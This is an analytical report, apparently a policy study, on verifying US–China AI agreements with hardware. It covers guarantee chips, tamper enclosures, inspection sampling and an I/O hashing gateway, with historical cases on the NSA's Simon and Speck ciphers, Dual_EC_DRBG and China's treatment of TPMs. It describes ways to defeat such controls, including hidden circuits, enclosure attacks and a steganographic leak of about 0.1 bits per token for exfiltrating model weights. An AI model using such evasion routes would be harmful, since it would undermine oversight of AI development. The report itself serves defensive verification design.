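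Requiring the two processors to agree protects the reports, but it also lets either one disable the chip by disagreeing, which gives each bloc a possible kill switch. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors and a majority vote, but that would require a third manufacturer that both blocs trust. The part that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both trust, perhaps several nested ones from different blocs.

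The enclosure is the hardest part to agree on. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification, but they have no comparable proof that a mesh and sensors will stop every drill, laser or probe, so weaknesses in a physical defence are harder to find in a review. Manufacturers also tend to keep these defences secret. Petrie and Aarne count only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for cryptographic hardware, and little is public about how any of them resists tampering. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. An enclosure for AI chips must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

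Publishing the design would remove whatever protection secrecy gives. But Aarne and Petrie argue, in discussing factory oversight, that the most dangerous attackers would be the participating states, which would know the details anyway. The same holds for a jointly designed enclosure, so publication would mainly help independent experts find flaws.

They therefore suggest different approaches for different parts. Reviewing an existing design may be enough for the software and the processor's logic, while the physical defences may need joint design. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to break. They reject this exchange for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

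### Matching the chip to the design

Inspectors cannot check a chip by rebuilding it, as they can a program, so they have to watch the factory or take the chip apart. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined the available defences from design to manufacturing and found that none was sufficient alone. An attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a component bought from another supplier, alter the chemical treatment of individual transistors, or swap the piece of silicon inside the package. A software update cannot repair a chip altered in any of these ways.

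Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of oversight. Some factory machines would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised another. Staff from each major bloc would watch production, and the guarantee processors would go to randomly chosen testing facilities that the manufacturer did not run. Inspectors would examine about one in a thousand finished devices much more closely, feeding them unexpected inputs, checking that their self-disabling mechanisms worked, and comparing detailed images of at least some of the chips with the design. Customers would receive randomly assigned devices so that an attacker could not deliberately buy a compromised batch.

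The value of the close examination depends on how many devices the attacker has altered. If inspectors examine a fraction p of all devices, each device has a chance of 1 − p of escaping. The chance that n compromised devices all escape is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of examining at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie use the same formula, although their footnote mistakenly describes it as the chance that inspectors examine none.

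| Compromised devices | 1 in 1,000 examined | 1 in 100 examined | 1 in 10 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a compromised device when they examine it. If they recognised only half, examining one device in a thousand would give them a 39% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, instead of 63%. Nobody knows the true detection rate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scanned chip matches its design files as an unsolved problem.

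Sampling works best against violations that need many chips. A state that wanted to train a large forbidden model would need thousands of compromised devices, and inspectors would probably find at least one. Sampling is less effective against model theft, which might take only one compromised device. FlexHEG devices could keep a model encrypted whenever it left them and release it only to other approved devices, but if a single compromised device received a copy, it could leak the model to be run on unrestricted hardware.

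Inspectors would have to examine about 26% of all devices to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten compromised devices. That is unrealistic, especially if imaging destroys the chip. Random allocation does not solve the problem either, because a state that bought a tenth of all devices would have a 65% chance of receiving at least one of ten that its agents had compromised. Build matching could therefore support a limit on large training runs long before it could guarantee that no model would leak.

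### What exists in late 2026

Developers have built some of the parts, but the complete system remains a proposal. Petrie and Aarne describe an early prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. Nvidia and AMD are developing commercial encryption and attestation for AI hardware. VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's integrated approach with AMD's use of open standards, but neither approach gives a rival state any control over the cryptographic keys. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab (HAIGL) planned to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later.

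In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. These include counting computation on the chip, proving cryptographically how a developer trained a model, and enforcing limits in hardware. Ansari classed on-chip counting as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

| Work | Estimated time |
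|---|---|
| Design and test one version of FlexHEG for fitting to existing chips | Under 2 years |
| Develop a tamper-evident enclosure ready for use | 1–3 years |
| Develop full on-chip mechanisms, then spread them widely | 1.5–4 years, then another 4 |
| Build FlexHEG into new chips and wait for them to displace older ones in frontier AI | 3.7–7.9 years |

The first estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the third from earlier work that Ansari cites, and the other two from Petrie and Aarne. The longest estimate, one of theirs, allows one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use in frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment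 by 2027. They estimated that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres it would monitor.

A long delay would make the exporter's chip less useful for verification. Ansari argues that hardware governance is practical partly because a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that this opportunity is shrinking. Beijing is already steering state-funded data centres towards Chinese chips, so a mechanism found only in Nvidia's chips would cover less and less of China's computing power. A separate part that engineers could add to chips from either country would stay useful for longer. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest models.

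### Verifying without the exporter's chip

Some newer designs monitor the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world instead of modifying the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that all data entering or leaving would pass through. The gateway would calculate a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The other state would receive only the hashes. It could later choose some of them and ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared work and check the result.

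The sampling formula works better here because checking a record doesn't destroy it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

The gateway does not need a processor that both states trust. An optical splitter on the cable that carries the hashes gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving. The gateway also substitutes random numbers for parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. A state that chose these numbers alone could hide a message in them, so each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. This design largely avoids the need to inspect chips for hidden circuits, because each side can check the other's equipment by watching what it sends.

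Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device and have tested parts of the design only in a software simulation. They identify a serious leak that the gateway would not stop. AI systems can produce slightly different outputs from the same calculation, and an operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, or fragment of text. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leak, and some developers have made progress on that.

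The gateway also works only if no other connection leaves the building, so someone has to monitor the site. China would avoid depending on an American chip but might have to accept foreign inspectors or cameras. On-site inspection is a familiar idea in this field, included in seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Only four include verification devices outside the chip.

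Another option is a small data centre that both states secure together. One state could submit a sample of its work, and the equipment would rerun it without showing the other state the model or the data. Baker and colleagues treat such clusters as something governments still have to build, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Still, a single joint site would be much easier to guard than security hardware spread across millions of chips.

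Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification. One uses features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices that monitor network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but that the layers based on people could start sooner. So if China refused American chip mechanisms, the two governments would still have other ways to verify an agreement.

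None of the devices can monitor a data centre that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten think that as violations require less computing, detecting hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. An open design would not help find these, and both states would continue to rely on intelligence agencies.

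The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, although it is unclear whether it will cover verification. They could start with a joint demonstration of the gateway, a much smaller step than a treaty. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a useful demonstration would need only one server running an AI model, the gateway and a second server to check the records. Engineers from both countries could build this setup and attack it together, using AI chips that each side already owns.

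## The rejection of the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers at ISO

No government has yet had to decide whether to trust an openly designed verification chip, but national standards bodies faced a similar decision between 2014 and 2018 about Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks into those of other countries, had designed the ciphers and published the designs. The United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose working group on cryptography cancelled the project in April 2018, although nobody had publicly broken either cipher.

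### Why a published cipher is a strong test

A block cipher encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, using a secret key that the sender and receiver share. It scrambles each block in many passes, called rounds. The version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key has 68 rounds, each made up of a few very simple operations on bits. Only the key has to stay secret, because even someone who knows every detail of a good cipher's design has no faster way to find the key than to try all the possibilities.

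A cipher is much easier to inspect than a chip because the specification is the whole product. NSA's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs*, a guide to Simon and Speck, explains that anyone may use them without a licence and can check their own version against sample results in the original paper. Confirming that a copy matches the published design, which is so difficult for chips, is therefore routine. The objection about control hardly arises, because the NSA holds no key to anyone's copy and cannot update it. The agency also receives no data from users. If publishing a design were enough to win trust, it should have been enough for Simon and Speck.

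But publication doesn't reveal what the designers know about their own design. In *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, two cryptographers who took part in the ISO discussions as critics, quote the question "Where are we going to install a backdoor, in the AND or the XOR?" AND and XOR are two of Simon's basic operations, and neither leaves obvious room for a secret. A backdoor that only the designer could use would also make the cipher a kind of public-key encryption, which normally needs more elaborate mathematics.

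Even without planting a weakness, the NSA might know of an attack that academics had not yet discovered. This had happened before. When IBM designed DES, an earlier American cipher, in the 1970s, both IBM and the NSA knew about a powerful method of attack that academics published only around 1990. The designers had used this knowledge to make the cipher stronger, but outsiders could not tell that from the specification.

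### Dual_EC_DRBG

The delegates had a recent reason to worry about secret knowledge. Encryption needs random numbers, for example to create keys, and in the 2000s the NSA promoted a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a type of mathematical curve. Anyone can multiply a point on the curve by a whole number, but recovering that number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s to produce its output, and multiplies P by s to produce the next secret number.

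Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can multiply the generator's output by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The result gives the next secret number, which is enough to compute all the "random" numbers that follow. The generator leaves out a small part of each output, but an attacker can try every value of the missing part.

The standard printed P and Q but did not show how the NSA had chosen them. ISO adopted the generator in November 2005. Two years later, mathematicians in private industry showed that it could contain this backdoor. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that deepened the suspicion. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters report from September 2017, describes a budget request for money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and other documents that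 present ISO's approval of Dual_EC_DRBG as a success. After the leaks, ISO and other standards bodies withdrew their support for the generator.

Publishing the design had allowed outsiders to find the possible backdoor, but they could not tell from the design whether anyone knew d. A repeatable procedure for choosing Q, published with the standard, could have removed most of that doubt. Publishing the reasons for a design along with the design itself lets others check that the designer had no freedom to choose something harmful.

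### From publication to cancellation

The NSA began work on Simon and Speck in 2011 and published them in June 2013, the month newspapers began reporting on Snowden's documents. Outside cryptographers soon tested the ciphers. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of Round-Reduced Simon and Speck*, Abed, List and colleagues described attacks on versions with up to slightly more than half the usual number of rounds. They considered these attacks only of academic interest.

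The United States proposed the ciphers for ISO's standard on lightweight cryptography in autumn 2014. The NSA said it wanted to make it easier for the Department of Defense to buy secure equipment on the commercial market. Ashur and Luykx point out that standardisation also makes it harder for a country to block products that use a cipher, because World Trade Organization agreements presume that national rules based on international standards comply with trade law. The decision at ISO could therefore affect which products a state with doubts about the NSA could later refuse.

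Much of the public record of these closed meetings comes from Ashur and Luykx, who campaigned against the ciphers. Their description of the NSA's behaviour is therefore one side's account, although the votes are easier to establish than the motives.

Of the four countries that gave their views in the first consultation, the United States and Russia supported the ciphers, and Germany and Norway opposed them. Many delegates wanted a design rationale, the document in which designers normally explain their choices and describe the attacks they have tried. Two of the NSA's designers were also the project's editors, responsible for resolving such objections. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of them replied that providing a rationale was not the designers' job. The NSA could point to *SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2015), a paper from that June that, according to its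 abstract, summarized the design rationale, but the delegates wanted the security analysis behind it.

Delegates also objected to the smallest versions. A cipher with small blocks starts to leak information after encrypting a modest amount of data, however good its design. The editors first removed the versions with 48-bit blocks and later all those with blocks under 128 bits. This made the proposal safer but weakened the case for it, because the smallest versions saved the most power and chip space.

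The countries voted three times.

| Ballot | State of the proposal | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | No design rationale; 64-bit blocks still included | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Summer 2017 | Design notes published; only 128-bit blocks left | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | Editors had refused to explain further | 14 | 8 | 64% |

These shares exclude abstentions, which numbered 26 in the first ballot. They may also overstate active support, since many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher and, according to Ashur and Luykx, approve proposals by default.

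The second ballot narrowly passed the two-thirds mark that can be enough at this stage. But ISO also requires consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues, and the opponents still objected. In Berlin in October 2017, they asked the editors whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. By the critics' account, the editors refused to answer either question.

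After the third ballot, the editors asked for a fourth. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. The parent committee later confirmed the cancellation.

The working group explained that the case for the ciphers was weak, that experts did not understand their security well enough, and that the designers had refused to disclose more. It added that the cancellation was not a statement about the security or quality of the algorithms.

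The NSA quoted that sentence in its August 2018 reply, the *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*. The agency attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit either cipher, and cited more than 70 outside security papers in support. It also noted that a solid majority had voted in favour each time, but that the proposal fell short of an "effective 75%" requirement. ISO's rules for the next stage do limit negative votes to a quarter of the total, so even the best result, 15 to 7, would have failed there.

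The attestation nearly answers the second Berlin question, but it came four months too late to affect the outcome. It might not have changed much anyway, because a delegate who suspected the NSA of hiding an attack would be unlikely to accept the agency's word that it had none. Other cryptographers can check an explanation of the design for themselves, whereas they would have to take the attestation on trust.

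### The dispute over security margins

The number of rounds is an example of what the delegates were missing. Additional rounds make a cipher slower but harder to attack, and the security margin is the share of rounds that the best attack cannot reach. Four years after publishing the ciphers, the NSA's designers released their long-awaited design notes, *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017). They stated that the margins averaged around 30% and were above 25% in every version.

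Critics tried to reproduce the figures from the notes themselves. The main attacks look for statistical patterns that survive the scrambling. In versions of Simon with 128-bit blocks, the strongest single pattern becomes too faint to use at 37 rounds. Several patterns can reinforce one another, however, and the notes estimated "very conservatively" that this could extend their reach by 50%. An attacker can also get past about one more round at each end. For the version with 68 rounds, this gives:

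37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds within reach

(68 − 57.5) ÷ 68 = 15% margin

That is well below the promised 25%. The designers responded by changing the 50% in their notes to 25%, which gives:

37 × 1.25 + 2 = 48.25 rounds within reach

(68 − 48.25) ÷ 68 = 29% margin

The designers explained that 50% had been a deliberate overestimate and that Simon would be secure at either figure. They may well be right, since the attack still fails with a margin of 15%. But they had almost doubled the margin by revising one estimate, and delegates could not reproduce the old estimate or the new one. The designers attributed the lower figure partly to internal analysis that they would not release.

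Ashur and Luykx add that the designers had privately told one expert that a detectable pattern probably survived 18 rounds. This remark apparently concerned the smallest version of Simon, where the strongest single pattern fades at 12 rounds, so it would match the original 50%. When delegates in Berlin asked about the round numbers, the editors reportedly answered that any native English speaker would have understood the notes.

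The designers left other choices unexplained. Tech Monitor quotes Ashur's complaint that they would not justify three matrices in Simon's key schedule, the procedure that derives a separate key for each round. Like the points in Dual_EC_DRBG, the matrices were published without an explanation of why they were chosen.

Even if Simon and Speck had no backdoor, the NSA had a reason not to list every attack it had tried on them, because the list would show other countries which attacks it knew. States working together on a tamper-proof enclosure would face the same conflict between demonstrating that the design is secure and keeping the attacks they know secret.

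### Distrust or missing reasons

One explanation for the rejection is that ISO would have rejected the ciphers because of the NSA's record, whatever the agency disclosed. Several delegates talked as if this were so. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked other cryptographers how ISO could expect people to use algorithms from a source that had recently compromised its standards. Both came from countries friendly to the United States. Soon after the vote, Ashur and Luykx (2018) argued in the presentation *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* that it did not matter whether the ciphers were secure, because there was so much doubt about them that adopting them would damage ISO's reputation.

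Yet distrust of the NSA did not always lead to a vote against its ciphers. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, told Reuters that trust in US government participants was now non-existent, but he supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them. After the decision, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018) that he doubted they contained backdoors. Many of the countries that voted against the ciphers in the first ballot cited the missing design rationale as a reason.

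The rival explanation is that the proposal failed because its designers disclosed too little. If so, the working group should have made similar demands of designers from other countries, and it did. Russia had proposed a cipher called Kuznyechik, which uses a fixed substitution table to replace each byte of data with another. In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) listed the properties the designers had wanted in the table and wrote that it came from a pseudorandom search, with no secret structure built in. The researcher Léo Perrin then published evidence of a structure in the table that was very unlikely to arise by chance.

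Nobody had turned this structure into an attack. Even so, *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records that delegates from Denmark, Austria, Britain, Germany and other countries wanted an explanation before going further. A Russian delegate argued that it would be "dumb" to weaken a cipher that Russia used for its own classified information. Tanja Lange, a cryptographer at the meeting, replied that the United States had recommended Dual_EC_DRBG for government use too. The group postponed Kuznyechik for six months, and ISO/IEC now lists as abandoned the amendment that would have added it to the standard. China's SM4 cipher entered the same standard in 2021. Dunkelman says the Chinese delegation supplied all of SM4's design documents without being asked.

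This comparison favours the second explanation, though not decisively. Russia's intelligence services are hardly more trusted than the NSA, so the Kuznyechik case could also show that delegates are strict with any designer they distrust. A Russian delegate complained that ISO's standards already included broken algorithms and others of unclear origin. He had a point, because the group did not ask every designer to explain as much. Delegates seem to have wanted more evidence from designers with bad reputations, but they did not treat that evidence as impossible to provide.

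Judging by the votes, the NSA might have met that demand. If two of the seven opponents in the second ballot had changed sides, the result would have been 17 to 5, or 77% in favour. A full explanation of the number of rounds and the matrices could plausibly have persuaded two countries. The NSA's two concessions, providing design notes and removing the smaller block sizes, together reduced the opposition by only one vote. But critics found almost no new security analysis in the notes, so that result is weak evidence of how delegates would have responded to a complete explanation.

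Countries also stood to lose very little by rejecting Simon and Speck, so their delegates could do so over an unproven doubt. ISO had already standardised two lightweight block ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA, and the NSA's own guide recommended the well-established AES wherever a device could run it. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters there were probably legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ciphers.

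### AES and SHA-2

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, shows how a government can get a cipher accepted abroad. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs. Fifteen teams entered, and each had to explain its design choices and estimate how well its cipher would resist attack. The teams then spent years attacking one another's designs in public, with a strong incentive to find flaws their rivals had missed. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and the US government later approved it for classified information. The process took less than four years, about as long as the failed attempt to standardise Simon and Speck.

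So American sponsorship was not the problem. As *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* points out, NIST standardised both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG. With AES, the United States also gave up control over the design, letting outsiders write it and agreeing in advance that a foreign team could win. It kept that control at ISO, where the NSA's staff were both the designers and the editors. For a verification chip, the equivalent of the AES process would be a competition that Chinese engineers could enter, judge and win, which is a much greater concession than letting them read a finished American design.

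SHA-2 is harder to fit into either explanation. The NSA designed this family of hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints of data, and NIST published it in the early 2000s without a full design rationale. Yet web browsers and Bitcoin rely on it, and people use it all over the world, including in countries that distrust the United States. An NSA origin or an incomplete rationale therefore doesn't automatically rule out a design.

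SHA-2, however, had several advantages over Simon and Speck. Its constants, the part of the design most likely to raise suspicion, come from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers, which left the NSA little freedom to choose harmful ones. It was also clearly needed, especially after researchers found serious weaknesses in its predecessor, SHA-1. By the time Snowden's documents appeared, outsiders had been trying to break SHA-2 for more than a decade, and replacing it everywhere would have been expensive. Simon and Speck were published around the time of the Snowden disclosures, when no one yet depended on them, so they had to gain trust before they could be widely adopted.

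### Simon and Speck in radio tags

ISO did adopt both ciphers through another committee. In November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan, it published standards for using them in radio frequency identification (RFID) tags, the small chips that companies attach to goods to track them. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* welcomed the decision and mentioned military supply chains among the uses. The standards are still in force, in second editions published in March 2026. The new Simon standard, ISO/IEC (2026), allows blocks of 64 and 96 bits, which the NSA had given up in the first committee to win votes.

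The NSA had already proposed the ciphers for radio tags while the main project was under way, so it may not have turned to tags to get around its defeat. But the tag standards came from a subcommittee that specialises in automatic identification and data capture, not the one whose cryptographers had spent three and a half years questioning the designers. The tag standards also cover a narrower use, and manufacturers can choose which of the permitted versions to support, so adopting the ciphers there required less confidence than adopting them in a general encryption standard.

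ISO rejected Simon and Speck in one committee and approved them in another within a year, with no new public explanation of their design in between. A wary government would therefore learn little about a verification chip from an ISO label alone. It would need to know which experts had examined the chip, whether its own were among them, and whether the designers had answered their questions.

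## The Trusted Platform Module and China's own version

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores a computer's secret keys and reports on the software the computer runs. It resembles an AI verification device more than a cipher does, because someone has to manufacture it and give it a key. A mainly American industry group wrote the specification. ISO approved the second version, TPM 2.0, in 2015, and the group listed China and Russia among the supporters. China nevertheless kept foreign-made TPMs out of computers sold there and licensed Chinese companies to make their own.

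### How the chip reports on a computer

*Trusted computing* is the general name for this technology. *TALUS* (2023), a technical report on secure hardware, describes the typical TPM as a separate chip on the main circuit board, with its own processor, a little memory and a random number generator. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique pair of keys, called the endorsement key. According to *Trust-in-the-Middle* (2015), the private half never leaves the chip. The TPM can also protect other keys, such as the one that unlocks an encrypted disk.

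The chip keeps a record of what the computer starts. When the owner switches the machine on, the first code to run calculates a hash of the next program and sends it to the TPM before starting that program. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's record. It can only ask the chip to combine the existing value with a new hash:

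new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

H is a hash function, and ‖ means that one value follows the other. If malware has replaced the second of three programs, the second step gives the wrong value, which goes into the third step and makes the final value wrong too. To hide the change, the malware would need to find an input that brings the record back to the expected value, which is practically impossible with a good hash function.

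Attestation works much as it does on Nvidia's chips. The recipient sends the TPM a random number so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The TPM signs this number and the recorded values with a key that traces back to the endorsement key, and the recipient compares the values with those of approved software. The TPM can also withhold a key unless the recorded values match the expected ones, so that a disk stays locked if someone has altered the startup software.

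The TPM does not itself examine the computer, so it depends on that first piece of code to provide accurate measurements. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a security module for an AI chip can likewise process false information correctly and still produce a worthless report.

### Fears of outside control

In 2003, AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM specification. The British security engineer Ross Anderson criticised the project in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He explained that a film company could demand a signed report before sending a film, and refuse any computer without an approved player. Whoever controlled the system around the chip would therefore gain "a huge amount of power". In one of his examples, Microsoft could put great pressure on Chinese users of pirated Office to pay, by having every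 compliant computer in the world refuse to open documents made with a pirated copy.

That objection is about how the chip would be used, since the chip would be working as described. Companies largely failed to turn TPMs into an anti-piracy system for films and music, but in 2003 nobody could be sure they would fail.

China already had reason to worry about chips that identify themselves. In 1999 Intel introduced the Pentium III, a processor with a serial number that others could check over the internet. WIK's *Trusted Computing* (2008), a German study, reports that China responded by disconnecting government and military PCs from the internet. In the following years China excluded Intel and Microsoft from public purchases worth several billion dollars. Anderson describes the serial number as a first step towards the TPM. He also traces the idea of checking software at startup partly to work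 that one of the idea's inventors had done for the NSA.

The standards body of an American ally objected to TPM 2.0 over who would control the chip. In October 2014 Germany's DIN (2014) asked for the draft standard to be withdrawn. It complained that the chip would be on when the customer received it, that the owner could not switch it off completely, and that some of its keys were outside the owner's control. DIN feared that German government computers could come under "alien control". It had found these problems by reading the specification, so more disclosure would not have removed them.

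### China's rules on foreign cryptography

Beijing dealt with the problem by controlling who could make the chips. Under rules from 1999, China treated commercial encryption technology as a state secret. Its cryptography regulator, the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA), chose which organisations could develop and manufacture the technology. Rules from 2005 banned the sale of foreign-made encryption products.

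In April 2006 Chinese officials reported that HP and Dell were selling computers in China with foreign-made TPMs. The companies answered that the chips only identified users and did not encrypt anything, but OSCCA ruled that TPMs were encryption products. WIK reports that both companies stopped selling computers with TPMs in China. ASUS and Sony then offered computers with TPMs from Sinosun, a Chinese company. China's 1999 rules covered encryption in general, and OSCCA confirmed in 2006 that they extended to TPMs, which first appeared in 2003. The journalist Josh Ye, in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*, dates the ban on foreign TPMs to 1999, before TPMs existed.

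Sinosun, like Lenovo, followed the published specification for TPM 1.2 rather than designing its chip from scratch, and OSCCA used the same specification to test Chinese chips. Intel and Microsoft helped the two companies with compatibility tests, hoping to protect their position in the Chinese market. OSCCA also licensed a third manufacturer, Jetway, which rejected compatibility and tried to develop everything itself, from the hardware to the applications. WIK knew of no company that used Jetway's chips.

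Chinese companies worked inside the Trusted Computing Group at the same time. Lenovo had a representative on its board by 2008, and the group later announced that Huawei had joined too.

### National algorithms and TPM 2.0

TPM 1.2 required RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for hashing. A Chinese company could make a compliant chip but could not replace these algorithms with Chinese ones. China developed its own Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms.

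| Algorithm | What it does | Common counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Signs data and exchanges keys | RSA, or elliptic-curve signatures |
| SM3 | Calculates hashes | SHA-256 |
| SM4 | Encrypts data in blocks | AES |

OSCCA has published all three, so foreign cryptographers can examine them just as Chinese ones can examine AES.

TPM 2.0 made the algorithms replaceable. The specification gives each permitted algorithm an identifier, which software uses to select it. In the formula above, H can be SHA-256 or SM3, and every other step stays the same. Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, which says the company designed and edited the specification, calls this feature crypto-agility. It also helps users move away from a broken algorithm. PUFsecurity, a chip security company, gives SM2, SM3 and SM4 as examples of algorithms that manufacturers can add to meet regional rules.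 A Chinese company can therefore make a single chip that follows the international specification and uses the national algorithms.

A computer's owner can choose only among the algorithms that the manufacturer has built in, and the Trusted Computing Group decides which algorithms receive an identifier. The group's requirements for PCs include RSA, SHA-256 and AES, so a Chinese manufacturer that wants to meet them has to support these three alongside China's national algorithms.

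DIN disliked this flexibility, which had made room for Chinese cryptography. Many different chips could now comply with the standard, and a manufacturer could leave out any command the specification did not require. Buyers could therefore be less sure how a compliant chip would behave.

### The vote at ISO

The Trusted Computing Group submitted TPM 2.0 through a fast procedure for specifications that an industry group has already published. DIN complained that this left too little time to consult national bodies, and it wanted a larger role for the security committee whose cryptographers later rejected the NSA's ciphers.

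In June 2015 the Trusted Computing Group announced that the standard, ISO/IEC 11889:2015, had passed its final ballot. It named 23 countries that had voted in favour, including China, Russia and the United States. Microsoft gave the same list in *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption*. ISO's public catalogue does not show how each country voted, so the evidence for the Chinese and Russian votes comes from the Trusted Computing Group, which had submitted the standard. The group had reason not to invent votes, since the countries concerned could have objected. Germany is not on the list, so it may have voted against the standard or abstained.

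Four months after China voted for the standard, *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a conference presentation in Washington, listed TPMs among the products that needed OSCCA certification and stated that nobody could lawfully sell or use foreign encryption products in China. So China had approved a standard under which its own companies could make and sell chips, while continuing to keep out foreign ones.

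Russia's reasons for voting for TPM 2.0 are harder to guess. It had also supported Simon and Speck in ISO's first consultation, so its vote is weak evidence that replaceable algorithms persuaded it.

### What Chinese computers use now

The restrictions still affected users in October 2021, when Microsoft released Windows 11, which required TPM 2.0. Ye reports that many people in China could not upgrade because their computers had no TPM. One complained on the social network Weibo that Dell had left the TPM out of laptops sold in China to comply with national policy.

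Lenovo's manual page *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* explains that the server's built-in TPM is not supported on the mainland, but that customers can install a card carrying either a TCM or a TPM. China has therefore not completely replaced the international design.

China has also continued to develop its own version. *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023), a Chinese standard for trusted computing platforms, is based on the TCM and SM2. In July 2025 the government planned to revise the national standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology* (2025).

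The international standard is changing too. DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026) lists a draft to replace the main part of the 2015 edition. The Trusted Computing Group has also published a TPM specification that includes two NIST-standardised algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. If China requires different ones, its manufacturers will again need the group to allow them in its specification.

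### Why China accepted the design

Anyone could read the TPM specification in 2006, but OSCCA still kept HP's and Dell's chips out of China, so publication was not enough to make them acceptable. It did allow Sinosun and Lenovo to make compatible chips without waiting for an American company to share its design.

Replaceable cryptography cannot explain China's first acceptance of the TPM either, because OSCCA licensed chips built to TPM 1.2, which required RSA and SHA-1. It better explains the 2015 vote, because by then China had published national algorithms to promote and TPM 2.0 could accommodate them. Chinese delegates still seem to dislike standards that fix the security technology. In July 2026 IEEE 802.1, an American-based standards group, answered a Chinese comment that its standard for synchronising clocks on a network relied on one particular security protocol. China did not oppose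 that standard outright, however, as no country voted against it.

The strongest evidence suggests that domestic manufacture made a TPM acceptable to China. In 2006 foreign companies could sell computers there with a TPM from the Chinese company Sinosun but not with a foreign one, although the two chips followed the same published specification and differed mainly in who had made them.

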